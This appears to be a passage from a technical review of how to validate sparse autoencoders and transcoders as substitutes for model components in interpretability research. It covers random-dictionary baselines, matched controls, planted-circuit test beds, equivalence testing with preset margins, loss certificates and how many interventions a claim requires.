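In a random or partly frozen dictionary, the features' directions or firing conditions stay at or near random values while the rest of the dictionary trains. If this control scores as well as the fully trained dictionary, the score doesn't depend on the features learned in training.

A random vector of the same length tests whether any change as large as the researcher's would have had the same effect. It is a weak control because it matches only the length, as the dispute over SAE errors showed. The difference between two randomly chosen activations, rescaled to that length, is a stronger control and takes no more work.

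Ablating a feature that fires often and strongly may disturb many predictions, including those under study. To control for this, the researcher also ablates other features that are equally active but associated with something else. Randomly chosen features or neurons are a poorer control, because ablating a group can have a larger effect than ablating random ones even if the group carries no content specific to the question.

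Training a substitute on a randomised network shows how much of its score comes from the text and the architecture. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on networks with random weights and, in several settings, got interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs trained on real networks. This control suits claims about features, but it is little use for checking whether a substitute preserves a behaviour, because an untrained network has no behaviour to preserve.

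A positive control is an effect the researcher knows exists. If the test misses it, a null result elsewhere is weak evidence that no effect exists. The simplest positive control for a substitute is to run the original module through the replacement code, which should change nothing. A supervised dictionary built for the task is a more demanding control.

Lamsiyah and colleagues also list null edits as useful controls. A null edit goes through the whole editing procedure but leaves every feature at its original strength. The model's output should not change if the SAE's error term is kept, so any change that appears when the term is left out is damage from reconstruction.

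### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began with artificial data for which they knew the true features. They drew 3,200 random directions $f_i$ in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation as

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, f_i$$

where $b_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is its strength. About 20 features were active at a time. They trained four SAE designs on this data, each with exactly 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active features, and counted a true feature as recovered if some entry had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

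When every feature was equally common, three of the designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200. TopK recovered 99.9%, so the task was possible. TopK keeps a fixed number of features on every input, whereas BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. Korznikov and colleagues think the stricter rule leaves training less room to find other ways of rebuilding the data.

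They then made some features far more common than others, as in real models. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. A circuit that relied on a rare feature would therefore not have shown up in any of these dictionaries, even though the average reconstruction looked reasonable.

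TopK's success also seems sensitive to how many features it may use. Lamsiyah and colleagues report another synthetic experiment in which its recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when that number rose from 20 to 50.

Variance explained may still help to compare dictionaries trained on the same data, though a value of 0.80 does not show how many of the features are right. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features. With 20 active features, the four designs ranked in the same order by variance explained as by feature recovery.

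Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three partly random ones. The first had random directions that never changed. The second had a random encoder, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each feature. In the third, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

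| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Probing accuracy is how well a single feature predicts a concept, such as the topic of a news story. The editing score measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without altering others. In another test, a language model described each feature and then used the description to predict where the feature fires. On that test, the fully trained dictionary scored 0.90 and the one kept near its random starting values scored 0.88.

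Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs and that current metrics cannot certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. Their evidence supports the claim about metrics better than the claim about baselines. Their main comparison picks the best baseline separately for each measure, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on all of them. Across both models and three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each figure is based on only three training runs.

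The strongest baseline is also far from random. Its encoder is fully trained, and training can also add a good deal of useful content to its directions, even though each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point. A direction at that limit can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its starting point, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit to 0.95, variance explained fell to 0.691, though the probing and editing scores fell much less.

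The editing test had little power outside layer 12. Its score averages success at changing the target fact and at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. The trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53 at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. One frozen dictionary for Llama explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485. The near-tie between trained and frozen SAEs at those layers suggests that the edits hardly worked with either, which a positive control would have revealed.

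A substitute can also pass a general fidelity check when its directions are mostly random. Korznikov and colleagues ran the models with each dictionary in place and measured cross-entropy and KL divergence. Dictionaries with random directions or random encoders did modestly worse than trained SAEs. The dictionary kept near its random starting point came close to fully trained SAEs of the older ReLU design, and sometimes beat them.

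Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train all three baselines on the same data, score them on the same measures over several training runs, and interpret the gap on each measure separately instead of giving one verdict. A natural extension to transfer tests is to search for a circuit in a frozen dictionary too. If that circuit transfers as well as the one found in the trained dictionary, the result doesn't depend on the learned features. They did not test transcoders, so the size of the gap for transcoders is unknown.

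### Why rejecting the nulls is not enough

A check can also reject every negative control because the controls were too easy. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) separates two kinds of test. A descriptive test measures the property that made a candidate look good, such as a high similarity score. A consequence test measures something else that should follow if the candidate is what the researcher says it is. The study reports three rates:

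- The null acceptance rate is the share of deliberately empty candidates that pass the descriptive test.
- The positive acceptance rate is the share of genuine candidates that pass it.
- The consequence agreement rate is the share of accepted candidates that also pass the consequence test.

One of its experiments fitted linear maps between the activations of two Pythia models. The descriptive test accepted a map if it explained more than half the variance on new text, or if linear CKA, a popular measure of similarity between two sets of activations, exceeded 0.5. The formula for CKA doesn't include the map. When the study applied a random rotation after the map, the typical variance explained fell from 0.82 to −0.96, while CKA stayed at 0.61. The descriptive test accepted 12 of 20 null maps. For the consequence test, the study made a change in the first model, carried it through the map into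 the second, and correlated the effects on the two models' outputs. This test rejected all 20 null maps and accepted all four genuine ones.

The SAE experiment had the opposite problem. The study trained TopK SAEs at two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, using separate portions of text for training the SAEs, labelling the features and testing the labels. It labelled each feature with the next token that was most over-represented when the feature fired:

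$$\text{enrichment} = \frac{P(\text{token} \mid \text{feature fires})}{P(\text{token})}$$

The descriptive test accepted a label if enrichment exceeded 4. Each of the four layers had four nulls: a random direction, a real feature's direction with its coordinates shuffled, the same direction with noise added, and a feature that almost never fired. The test rejected all 16 nulls.

That result is weaker than it sounds because none of the nulls had an enrichment above 1.2, while the real features used to make the noisy copies scored between 137 and 187. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* itself says that this suite "tests little". Even if the 16 nulls were independent, zero acceptances would be compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to about 17%. A harder null would keep everything about a feature except the property being tested, such as a noisy copy that retained much of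 the enrichment.

For the consequence test, the study took the 150 most enriched features at each layer, removed each feature's contribution from the model on the held-out text, and measured how much the prediction loss rose. If the label is right, the loss should rise more where the labelled token comes next ($\Delta L_C$) than elsewhere ($\Delta L_{\neg C}$):

$$S = \frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}}{\text{SE}\big[\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}\big]}$$

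A feature passed if $S$ was above 1.96 and $\Delta L_C$ was positive. Each feature had three matched controls from the same layer, with similar firing rates and strengths but different labels. The study tested these controls on the token of the feature they were matched to. Of the 600 features, 191 had labels too rare in the held-out text to test and 4 had no suitable control, which left 405.

The test supported 45% of the enriched features and 0.5% of the matched controls. The difference was 45 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 29 to 58, and it was positive at all four layers. Enrichment therefore gives some information about what a feature does, but more than half of the accepted labels failed. If the untestable features count as failures, the share of enriched features supported drops to 31%.

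Some of those failures could come from the test itself. As a positive control, the study removed the direction that most directly affects the labelled token's logit. In Pythia-160M, the test detected this removal 90% of the time but supported only 40% of the enriched features. If the two kinds of effect are equally easy to detect, low sensitivity explains only a small part of the shortfall. The results for Pythia-410M lack a valid positive control because this one failed. At layer 8, removing the direction had the wrong relative effect in 93% of cases, although the test supported 42% of the real features at that layer.

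The choice of intervention also mattered. Switching a feature on where it was normally inactive supported 65% of the labels, and 30% had support from neither intervention. The activation test had no matched controls, so the 65% figure may be partly due to general effects of adding activity.

The study fixed its main comparison before the first run with matched controls but revised the analysis after seeing the result. The revisions included changes to how it defined a feature's concept and how it removed the feature. The first run gave 46% against 7% for the controls, so the main conclusion does not depend on the revisions, though the very low control rate in the revised analysis might.

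### Calibrating a check on models with known circuits

A random dictionary is obviously bad, so a check that rejects it may still miss subtler faults, such as the skipped steps and memorised inputs described earlier. To measure how well a check detects those faults, researchers need models whose circuits they know. Tracr, a tool by Lindner and colleagues, produces such models by compiling short programs written in a language called RASP into transformer weights.

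Calibration would work as follows. The researcher takes a set of such models and prepares several substitutes for each, some of which keep the program's steps while others skip or merge them. The known program determines which are good, using a different measure from the check under test, since otherwise the calibration is circular. The check then has two error rates: the false pass rate $\alpha$, which is the share of bad substitutes that pass, and the false rejection rate $\beta$, the share of good ones that fail. If a proportion $g$ of all substitutes are good, the probability that one which passes is good is

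$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{(1-\beta)\,g}{(1-\beta)\,g + \alpha\,(1-g)}$$

Suppose a check passes 6 of 40 bad substitutes and rejects 4 of 40 good ones, so its false pass rate $\alpha$ is 0.15 and its false rejection rate $\beta$ is 0.10. If half of all substitutes are good, a substitute that passes has an 86% chance of being good. If only a fifth are good, the chance is 60%. With just 40 bad cases, the false pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 29%.

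No published study appears to have measured these two rates for SAEs or transcoders used as substitutes. Researchers have used planted circuits mainly to evaluate methods for finding circuits. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 86 small transformers, is the largest such effort here. Gupta and colleagues built it because Tracr's models look unlike trained ones. Most of the weights and activations in Tracr's models are zero, and no two features share a direction.

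Gupta and colleagues instead trained ordinary transformers to follow known circuits. Of these circuits, 85 came from Tracr programs and one was a simplified circuit for indirect object identification. During training, they copied an activation from one input's run into another's, made the matching change in the known circuit, and penalised the transformer if its output differed from the circuit's. They also copied activations in components outside the circuit and penalised any change in the transformer's output. Without this second step, those components still affected the answers.

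Earlier work had found little difference between two methods of discovering circuits, ACDC and Subnetwork Probing, but ACDC was clearly better on 16 of the models with planted circuits ($p \approx 0.0004$). Some of this difference could be a side effect of how Gupta and colleagues made the models. The trained models had unusually small gradients, which may have put Subnetwork Probing at a disadvantage because it relies on gradients.

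Planted circuits have a further limit in transfer tests, because the training keeps outside components from influencing the answer only on inputs from the task. On other inputs those components may start to matter, which would make the planted circuit incomplete. If a calibration changes the type of input, the circuit therefore has to be confirmed again on the new inputs. Gupta and colleagues also found that setting outside components to zero could change the output even on the task, and they say the circuits may therefore not be entirely true.

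They did not evaluate SAEs, because each model performs one small task and has too few features for a fair test. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a test bed better suited to substitutes, a five-layer language model trained on simple children's stories. Each MLP in the model activates exactly 8 of its 8,192 neurons per token, so its output is a sum of 8 known vectors, which is the structure that SAEs and transcoders try to recover.

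They trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 entries and 8 active features to match the MLP. The SAE's normalised error was 0.038, but the average cosine similarity between a true output vector and the closest SAE vector was 0.465. The transcoder had an error of 0.010 and a similarity of 0.709. By a rough calculation, 8,192 random directions in this 256-dimensional space would give a similarity of about 0.24, so the SAE had learned something about the true vectors, but much less than you would expect from its small error.

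The transcoder has nearly the same form as the MLP it replaces, which could explain why it did best. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina respond that it still did best when they changed how many features it could use or how it selected them. This weakens the objection, but ordinary MLPs are dense, and the transcoder's advantage might be smaller on them. The known neurons also provide a reference only for features, not for whole circuits.

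### Whether planted circuits are too easy

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) raises the main objection to such models, which is that findings from a synthetic transformer may not hold for a naturally trained one. A compiled program keeps its steps separate, while a trained network may spread each step over many components that also do other work. A check that catches every bad substitute in a compiled model could therefore miss many in a trained one. TopK, for example, recovered nearly every feature in the toy data, but on real activations its frozen baselines were again competitive with the trained version.

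Gupta and colleagues give the best reply. They accept that their models are small and simple, but argue that a method that can't find the right circuit even there will not give faithful results in a large language model. On this view, failure on a planted circuit is strong evidence against a method, while success only justifies trying it on harder tests. For a substitute check, the false pass rate on planted circuits would be a lower bound on the rate in real models.

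The reply holds only if the planted model is easier in every relevant way. Its small gradients may make it harder, and an SAE might do badly on a model with a handful of features but well on one with thousands. Before treating a failure as evidence against a check, a researcher should see whether something unusual about the planted model caused it.

Making the test progressively harder would also help. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate their sparse one. Its normalised error was 0.078, but a typical neuron mixed about 150 of the original neurons. Researchers could calibrate a check first on the sparse MLP and then on the dense one, where the reference features are still available but no longer correspond to individual neurons. Nobody has yet reported doing this for substitutes.

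### A set of controls that a study could afford

The following selection is an inference from these studies, and no published standard requires it.

| Control | Extra work | What remains untested without it |
|---|---|---|
| The original module run through the replacement code, and a null edit | A few runs | Whether the code itself changes the model |
| Three features matched on firing rate and strength for each feature tested | A few runs per feature | Whether any equally active feature would have had the same effect |
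| A direction or supervised dictionary with a known effect on the behaviour | Little or no training | Whether a null result only reflects an insensitive test |
| A dictionary with frozen random directions, taken through the whole procedure | One more training run | Whether the learned features contribute to the score |
| Good and bad substitutes in a few planted-circuit models | Training on very small models | How often the check passes a bad substitute or rejects a good one |

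For a large model, the frozen dictionary is the control that needs the most compute, but the amount is moderate. Each of the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained took about 12 hours on a single GPU. Random directions drawn to match the spread of real activations are a harder baseline to beat than evenly spread ones. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they explained 57.0% of the variance, compared with 43.0% for evenly spread directions.

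A transfer study can usually leave out the randomised network, because its claim is about a behaviour that such a network lacks. If there is time for only two controls, the known effect and the frozen dictionary are the best choice. Without the known effect, a null result could come from a test that detects nothing. The frozen dictionary is needed to check whether a positive result came from a circuit that any large dictionary would have supplied.

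## Setting a pass mark when no correct answer is known

Controls show how good and bad substitutes score on a check, but a researcher still has to decide which score counts as a pass. If the model has a planted circuit, the researcher can use the known answer to decide. In a naturally trained model, nobody knows the true circuit or whether it should transfer, so the result of the transfer test can't show whether the substitute was sound. The circuit might transfer because of a shortcut in the substitute, or it might correctly fail to transfer even though the substitute is sound.

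Judging the substitute by the transfer result also biases the study. Suppose a researcher trains three substitutes, tries the circuit in each, and keeps whichever shows transfer. If the circuit doesn't transfer and each test has an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 14%. Rechecking fidelity only after a null result introduces a similar bias. To avoid this, the researcher has to set the pass mark before the transfer test and base it on other evidence.

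Work on circuits offers some precedent for this. Under Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion I2 — Sufficiency*, one of a set of proposed standards for interpretability claims, researchers state in advance how much of the full model's behaviour the circuit must reproduce, and the suggested minimum is 70%. It lists 87% for the best-known circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small and 93% for a subject-verb agreement circuit. A minimum of 70% would be too low for a substitute, because the circuit's losses come on top of the substitute's. If the substitute keeps 70% of the behaviour and the circuit keeps 70% of what remains, the circuit reproduces only 49% of the original behaviour.

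### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

An ordinary significance test assumes that the substitute changes nothing and looks for evidence against that assumption. Small or noisy experiments rarely find such evidence, so a researcher who treats "no significant difference" as a pass can pass a substitute by testing too few prompts.

Equivalence testing reverses the starting assumption. The researcher chooses a margin $\delta$, the smallest change that would matter, and tests

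$$H_0: |\Delta| \ge \delta \quad\text{against}\quad H_1: |\Delta| < \delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the true average change in the behaviour's score. The substitute passes only if the data rule out $H_0$. In the usual procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), the researcher tests separately whether the score could have fallen by $\delta$ or more and whether it could have risen by $\delta$ or more, and has to reject both. Running two tests normally calls for a stricter threshold, but *Multiple testing* (2026) explains why that is unnecessary here. The score can't have both fallen and risen by that much, so at most one of the two hypotheses is true, and there is only one chance to reject a true one.

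*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) gives a simpler form of the rule. A test with error rate $\alpha$ passes exactly when the $1-2\alpha$ confidence interval lies inside the margin, so a test at the 5% level uses a 90% interval. The paper recommends reporting the interval together with the margin, so readers can see how a different margin would change the decision.

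In an invented example, the substitute changes the mean logit difference by −0.20, with a standard error of 0.15, and the margin is 0.30. An ordinary significance test gives a p-value of about 0.18, so the change is not statistically significant. The 90% interval is −0.20 ± 1.645 × 0.15, or −0.45 to 0.05. This extends beyond −0.30, so the substitute fails. The data are compatible with no change, but also with a drop of 0.45, one and a half times the margin.

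This failure doesn't prove damage, because the experiment was too small to settle the question. With a standard error of 0.15, even a substitute whose true average change was zero would pass only 28% of the time. To raise that chance to 80%, the researcher would need a standard error of about 0.10, which takes slightly more than twice as many independent prompts. It is best to do this calculation before collecting data.

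Conversely, in a large experiment, a substitute can pass even though the change it causes is statistically significant. For example, a mean change of −0.05 with a standard error of 0.02 is significant, but the 90% interval runs from −0.08 to −0.02, so the substitute passes easily.

The average score can hide damage, such as a bias towards singular verbs that raises some scores and lowers others. The researcher should therefore apply the margin to each group of prompts separately and also limit the number of prompts on which the answer may change. Requiring a pass on every check doesn't make a bad substitute more likely to pass, so it needs no statistical correction. It does make a good substitute more likely to fail, since one that passes each of five independent checks 90% of the time passes all five only 59% of the time.

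An interval calculated over prompts also applies only to the substitute tested. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* treats each training run as one observation. To claim that a certain kind of transcoder preserves a behaviour, a researcher would likewise need to train several transcoders separately and treat each as one observation.

### Choosing the margin

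The margin matters more than the choice of test. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) points out that a test's error guarantee holds only relative to the margin, which is often hard to justify. With a margin of 2 logits, a badly damaged substitute could pass even if the test's error rate was 5%, as intended.

Researchers can avoid choosing a margin by reporting the smallest one that the data would have passed, which is about 0.45 in the invented example. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports such figures for its null results but calls them exclusion bounds, because they show which effects the data rule out and don't establish equivalence. One of its replications had an estimated effect of only −0.08 standard deviations but a bound of 0.43. The paper treats that result as inconclusive because 0.43 is wider than any margin it could have defended.

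A better margin comes from the size of the effect that matters. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) tested whether eight models, which it calls the ceiling models, were equivalent on a measure called fidelity deviation. It set the margin at 5 percentage points because the gap between that group and a separate high-fidelity group was 30 to 48 points. For a substitute component, the corresponding gap is between the score expected on the second task if the circuit transfers and the score expected if it doesn't. If those scores are, for example, about 2.1 and 0.6 logits, a margin of 0.30 is a fifth of the gap, so a change of that size is unlikely to turn a clear success into a clear failure.

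Controls can show whether the margin is reasonable. If a dictionary with frozen random directions passes, the margin is too wide to show that the learned features matter. If two runs of the original model differ by more than the margin, the margin is too narrow for the experiment's noise. The researcher can adjust the margin based on these controls, but only before seeing how the substitute scores.

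The written plan should include the margin and the reason for it, the prompts and groups, the sites of the substitutes, and what the researcher will do if the result is inconclusive. For example, the researcher might add up to 1,000 prompts, then abandon the substitute if the interval still crosses the margin. This advice is an inference from equivalence testing in other fields, and no interpretability standard requires it.

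Adding prompts after looking at the results invalidates an ordinary confidence interval, which is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance. Someone who checks after every hundred prompts and stops at the first pass will accept too many bad substitutes. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) adapts the confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all hold at once however often the researcher looks. It applies this method to tests that make matching interventions in a model and in a simpler version of it, such as a compressed network or a circuit. Each test gives a disagreement score between 0 and 1. The researcher sets a minimum fidelity $F_0$ and can stop as soon as the upper bound on average disagreement falls below $1-F_0$.

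This flexibility requires more data. For a sample size fixed in advance, the simplest 95% interval is the average plus or minus

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}$$

which is 0.05 after 738 interventions. The simplest confidence sequence gives 0.11 at the same point. In Asiaee's experiments, a version that adapts to the variance of the scores reduced the number of interventions by a factor of 10 to 30.

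Asiaee also stresses that a certified fidelity holds only for a stated distribution of interventions. Swapping each internal variable with probability 0.1 is a much milder test than swapping it with probability 0.5, so a substitute could reach 95% agreement on the first test and fail the second. A pass mark of "95% agreement under intervention" is therefore incomplete unless the researcher also specifies which interventions to use and how often.

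### A certificate for sparse autoencoders

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, propose a pass mark specific to SAEs. They replace one layer's activation with an SAE's reconstruction and use the substituted model to calculate an upper bound on the original model's average loss. If the bound is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens, they call the bound a non-vacuous certificate and treat the SAE as sufficiently informative.

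The bound needs a loss with a known maximum, so they mix each model's predictions half and half with a uniform distribution. The loss then varies over a range of width $W$, which is almost exactly $\log_2 V$ bits for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. They also run the SAE on a separate calibration text and record every feature that is ever among the 64 most active. These features form the pool. With probability at least $1-\alpha$ over $N$ new passages, the original model's true average loss $R(M)$ satisfies

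$$R(M) \le \hat R_{\text{pool}} + \hat\epsilon_{\text{loss}} + W\hat\eta + 2W\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\alpha)}{2N}} + W\sqrt{\frac{\ln(6/\alpha)}{2N}}$$

The proxy risk $\hat R_{\text{pool}}$ is the measured loss of the substituted model when the SAE may use only features from the pool.

The reconstruction loss gap $\hat\epsilon_{\text{loss}}$ is the absolute difference in loss between the original model and the substituted model with all features available, averaged over passages. An increase in loss on one passage therefore can't cancel a decrease on another, but increases and decreases within the same 32-token passage can still cancel.

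The support mismatch $\hat\eta$ is the share of new inputs that need a feature outside the pool. The restricted SAE could behave quite differently on those inputs, so the formula uses the largest possible difference, $W$, for each of them.

The last two terms allow for sampling error and shrink as $N$ grows.

For Llama-3-8B at layer 30 with 10,000 passages, the proxy risk is 6.206 bits, the loss gap is 0.915, the mismatch term is about 0.049 and the sampling terms are 0.748. These sum to 7.92 bits, compared with 16.97 for a uniform guess.

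Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also calculate a stricter version that holds for every pool of the same size at once. The table gives both versions, in bits, at the first sample size where the stricter one beat a uniform guess.

| | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | 2,000 | 3,008 | 5,008 |
| Original model's loss | 7.2 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| Substituted model's loss | 7.4 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
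| Certificate | 9.2 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| Stricter certificate | 14.0 | 16.9 | 16.5 |
| Uniform guess | 15.6 | 18.0 | 17.0 |

All three models pass, but this shows less than it might seem to, because the certificate bounds the original model's loss, which researchers can measure directly without an SAE. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that a direct bound is much tighter (5.6 bits for Llama in the table's setting). They argue that going through the SAE instead tests whether the reconstruction keeps enough predictive information to support a bound at all.

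A uniform guess is a very lenient pass mark for that question. With unlimited data and no mismatch, the SAE passes if the substituted model's loss plus the gap is below $\log_2 V$. Any increase in loss from the substitution counts twice, once in each term, so the average loss can rise by up to half the difference between the original model's loss and that of a uniform guess before the SAE fails. For Llama-3-8B, that is about 5.8 bits, or 4 nats. By comparison, Yan and colleagues allowed a difference of 0.001 nats when they matched substitutes before comparing circuits.

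The results for individual layers of Llama-3-8B show that the bar is lenient. The SAE at layer 20 passes with enough data, even though the substituted model's top token matches the original's at only 36% of positions. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, is 44%, against 63% for the original. At layer 16, where the two models agree on only 18% of top tokens, the certificate fails, but by less than 0.1 bits. It fails only because of the mismatch term, since the proxy risk and the loss gap add up to 16.2 bits, below the 17.0 bits for a uniform guess. At layer 30, a longer calibration text reduced the mismatch from 25% to 0.3% without noticeably changing the SAE's fidelity, so the same step might have let layer 16 pass.

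The certificate is more useful for diagnosis. It distinguishes between damage caused by reconstruction, gaps in the calibration data, and too few test passages, which need different remedies. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal say that it covers only average predictive loss, not whether features are interpretable or have the right causal role.

A researcher could keep its measurements and set a stricter limit on the loss gap alone. At layer 30 with 10,000 passages, the upper bound on that gap is about 1.2 bits, which would exceed any demanding margin. A limit on average loss would still test only general fidelity, so the behaviour under study would need its own margin.

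### Conditions borrowed from tests of circuits

Researchers have also proposed formal tests for circuits and other explanations of a model. Some of these conditions also apply to substitutes.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* includes a test that it calls equivalence. It compares the task scores of the circuit and the full model on each input and starts from the assumption

$$H_0: \left|P(\text{circuit scores higher}) - \tfrac12\right| < \epsilon$$

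with $\epsilon = 0.1$ in the main results. Rejecting this shows that the two are not equivalent. Keeping it counts as passing, which is the weakness that equivalence testing in the usual sense was designed to avoid, because a small dataset makes passing easier. The study acknowledges that it did not examine how often the test misses a real difference.

To adapt the test to a substitute, a researcher could require the confidence interval for this probability to lie entirely between 0.4 and 0.6. The test would still measure only how often one model scores higher, not by how much, so a substitute that scores 3 logits lower than the original on half the prompts and 0.01 higher on the other half would pass. The test also needs a rule for ties. Without one, a perfect copy would fail because it never scores higher than the original.

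The study's sufficiency test is easier to adapt. It checks whether a circuit is closer to the full model than at least 90% of random circuits are. For a substitute, dictionaries with frozen random directions could replace the random circuits. Showing at the 5% level that the trained dictionary beats at least 90% of such dictionaries would require at least 29 of them, even if the trained one beat them all, since $0.9^{29}$ is just under 0.05. At the 12 hours per dictionary that Korznikov and colleagues reported, that would take about 350 hours on a single GPU. Requiring the trained dictionary to beat a few frozen ones by a preset margin is more practical but supports a weaker claim.

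Of the remaining tests, the independence test checks whether removing the circuit leaves any trace of the original performance, and the minimality test checks for unnecessary connections. Only the two circuits compiled into models by hand passed every strict test. The circuits for indirect object identification and for comparing years failed all of them, although both were much closer to the full model than random circuits of the same size. A strict pass mark can therefore reject something informative, which is a reason to report the score as well as the pass or fail result.

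Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, give conditions that fit substitutes better. They treat a model as a sequence of steps and an interpretation as a readable program with the same number of steps. Functions translate between the model's activations and the program's values. Let $M_i$ be the model with only step $i$ replaced by the program's version, and $M_{1..i}$ the model with every step up to $i$ replaced. Two of the axioms then say that for every $i$,

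$$P\big[M_i(x) = M(x)\big] \ge 1-\epsilon, \qquad P\big[M_{1..i}(x) = M(x)\big] \ge 1-\epsilon$$

The first axiom is component replaceability, and the second is prefix replaceability. Two parallel axioms, component equivalence and prefix equivalence, compare the internal values after each step instead of the final outputs.

Meeting the conditions on single steps doesn't guarantee meeting the conditions on sequences of steps, because errors can accumulate. If each of 16 steps gives a wrong internal value on 5% of inputs, the whole sequence could go wrong on up to 80% of inputs. Palumbo and colleagues observe that one influential study of a model trained on modular addition provided the kind of evidence that the single-step conditions require, but not the kind that the conditions on sequences require.

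These tests can be used when nobody knows the correct answer, because the original model's output serves as the reference. The researcher counts the inputs on which the outputs differ and calculates a confidence interval for the true rate of differences. If there are no differences on 59 independent inputs, the one-sided 95% upper limit on that rate is just under 5%.

| Condition | Use for a substitute |
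|---|---|
| Equivalence of task scores | Applies if the researcher has to demonstrate equivalence and sets a rule for ties |
| Sufficiency against random circuits | Applies with frozen dictionaries as the comparison |
| Independence and minimality | Do not apply, since they concern which parts belong to a circuit |
| Component replaceability | Applies when one substitute runs at a time |
| Prefix replaceability | Applies when all substitutes up to a given layer run together |
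| Component and prefix equivalence | Apply once the researcher has defined when two internal states match |

The last row needs a definition because Palumbo and colleagues require exact equality, which only works for discrete values. Their tests on outputs therefore use the model's top choice instead of its logits. This makes the replaceability axioms a form of top-1 agreement, which misses any change in the logits that leaves the top choice the same. They should therefore supplement the equivalence test on the logit difference.

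### How many interventions a claim needs

A pass mark is useful only if the experiment could show whether the substitute meets it. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, developed a theory of which claims about a network's inner workings a finite number of experiments can establish. A claim has the form "this quantity is greater than $c$". Let $\theta$ be the way the network actually works and $\mathcal{H}$ the set of possible networks for which the claim is false. The information distance is

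$$D^* = \max_w \inf_{\theta' \in \mathcal{H}} \sum_a w_a\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(P^a_\theta \,\|\, P^a_{\theta'}\big)$$

where $a$ is an intervention that the researcher can make, $w_a$ is the share of trials spent on it, and $P^a_\theta$ is the distribution of its results. $D^*$ therefore measures how much each trial reveals, on average, about the difference between the real network and the most similar one for which the claim is false.

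If $D^*$ is zero, no amount of data can establish the claim. Otherwise, any method that is sure to confirm a true claim eventually, and asserts a false one with probability at most $\alpha$, needs on average at least

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. He, Wu and colleagues also describe a procedure whose cost approaches this minimum as $\alpha$ becomes very small.

Researchers can use the formula to plan an experiment. Suppose the claim is that a substitute gives the same answer as the original in more than 90% of matched interventions, and the true rate is 95%. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the researcher needs at least 180 interventions. If the true rate is 91%, the minimum rises to about 5,200. This is about 29 times as many interventions for a true rate five times closer to the pass mark, because near the pass mark the number needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance.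 A pilot run can therefore show whether a proposed pass mark would require more interventions than the researcher can run.

He, Wu and colleagues tested their theory on seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. They looked for small sets of attention heads that carry the answer to a task. In each test, they patched the chosen heads with their outputs on another prompt and checked whether the model switched to that prompt's answer. Before the main tests, they registered claims such as "at most three heads are enough to succeed more than 90% of the time", along with a predicted range for the number of interventions. They certified 220 of the 223 claims they audited, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. The number fell within the predicted range in 89% of cases.

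The audits show that researchers can predict how much testing a claim will need and then test it without knowing the true circuit. The 220 successes don't mean that nearly all claims about circuits are true, because He, Wu and colleagues registered claims that a pilot had already supported and ran only those predicted to need a manageable amount of testing. The 5% error limit also applies to each claim separately, although every certified set exceeded its threshold on new prompts. The audits covered heads in original models, and nobody appears to have used the method to certify an SAE or transcoder as a substitute.

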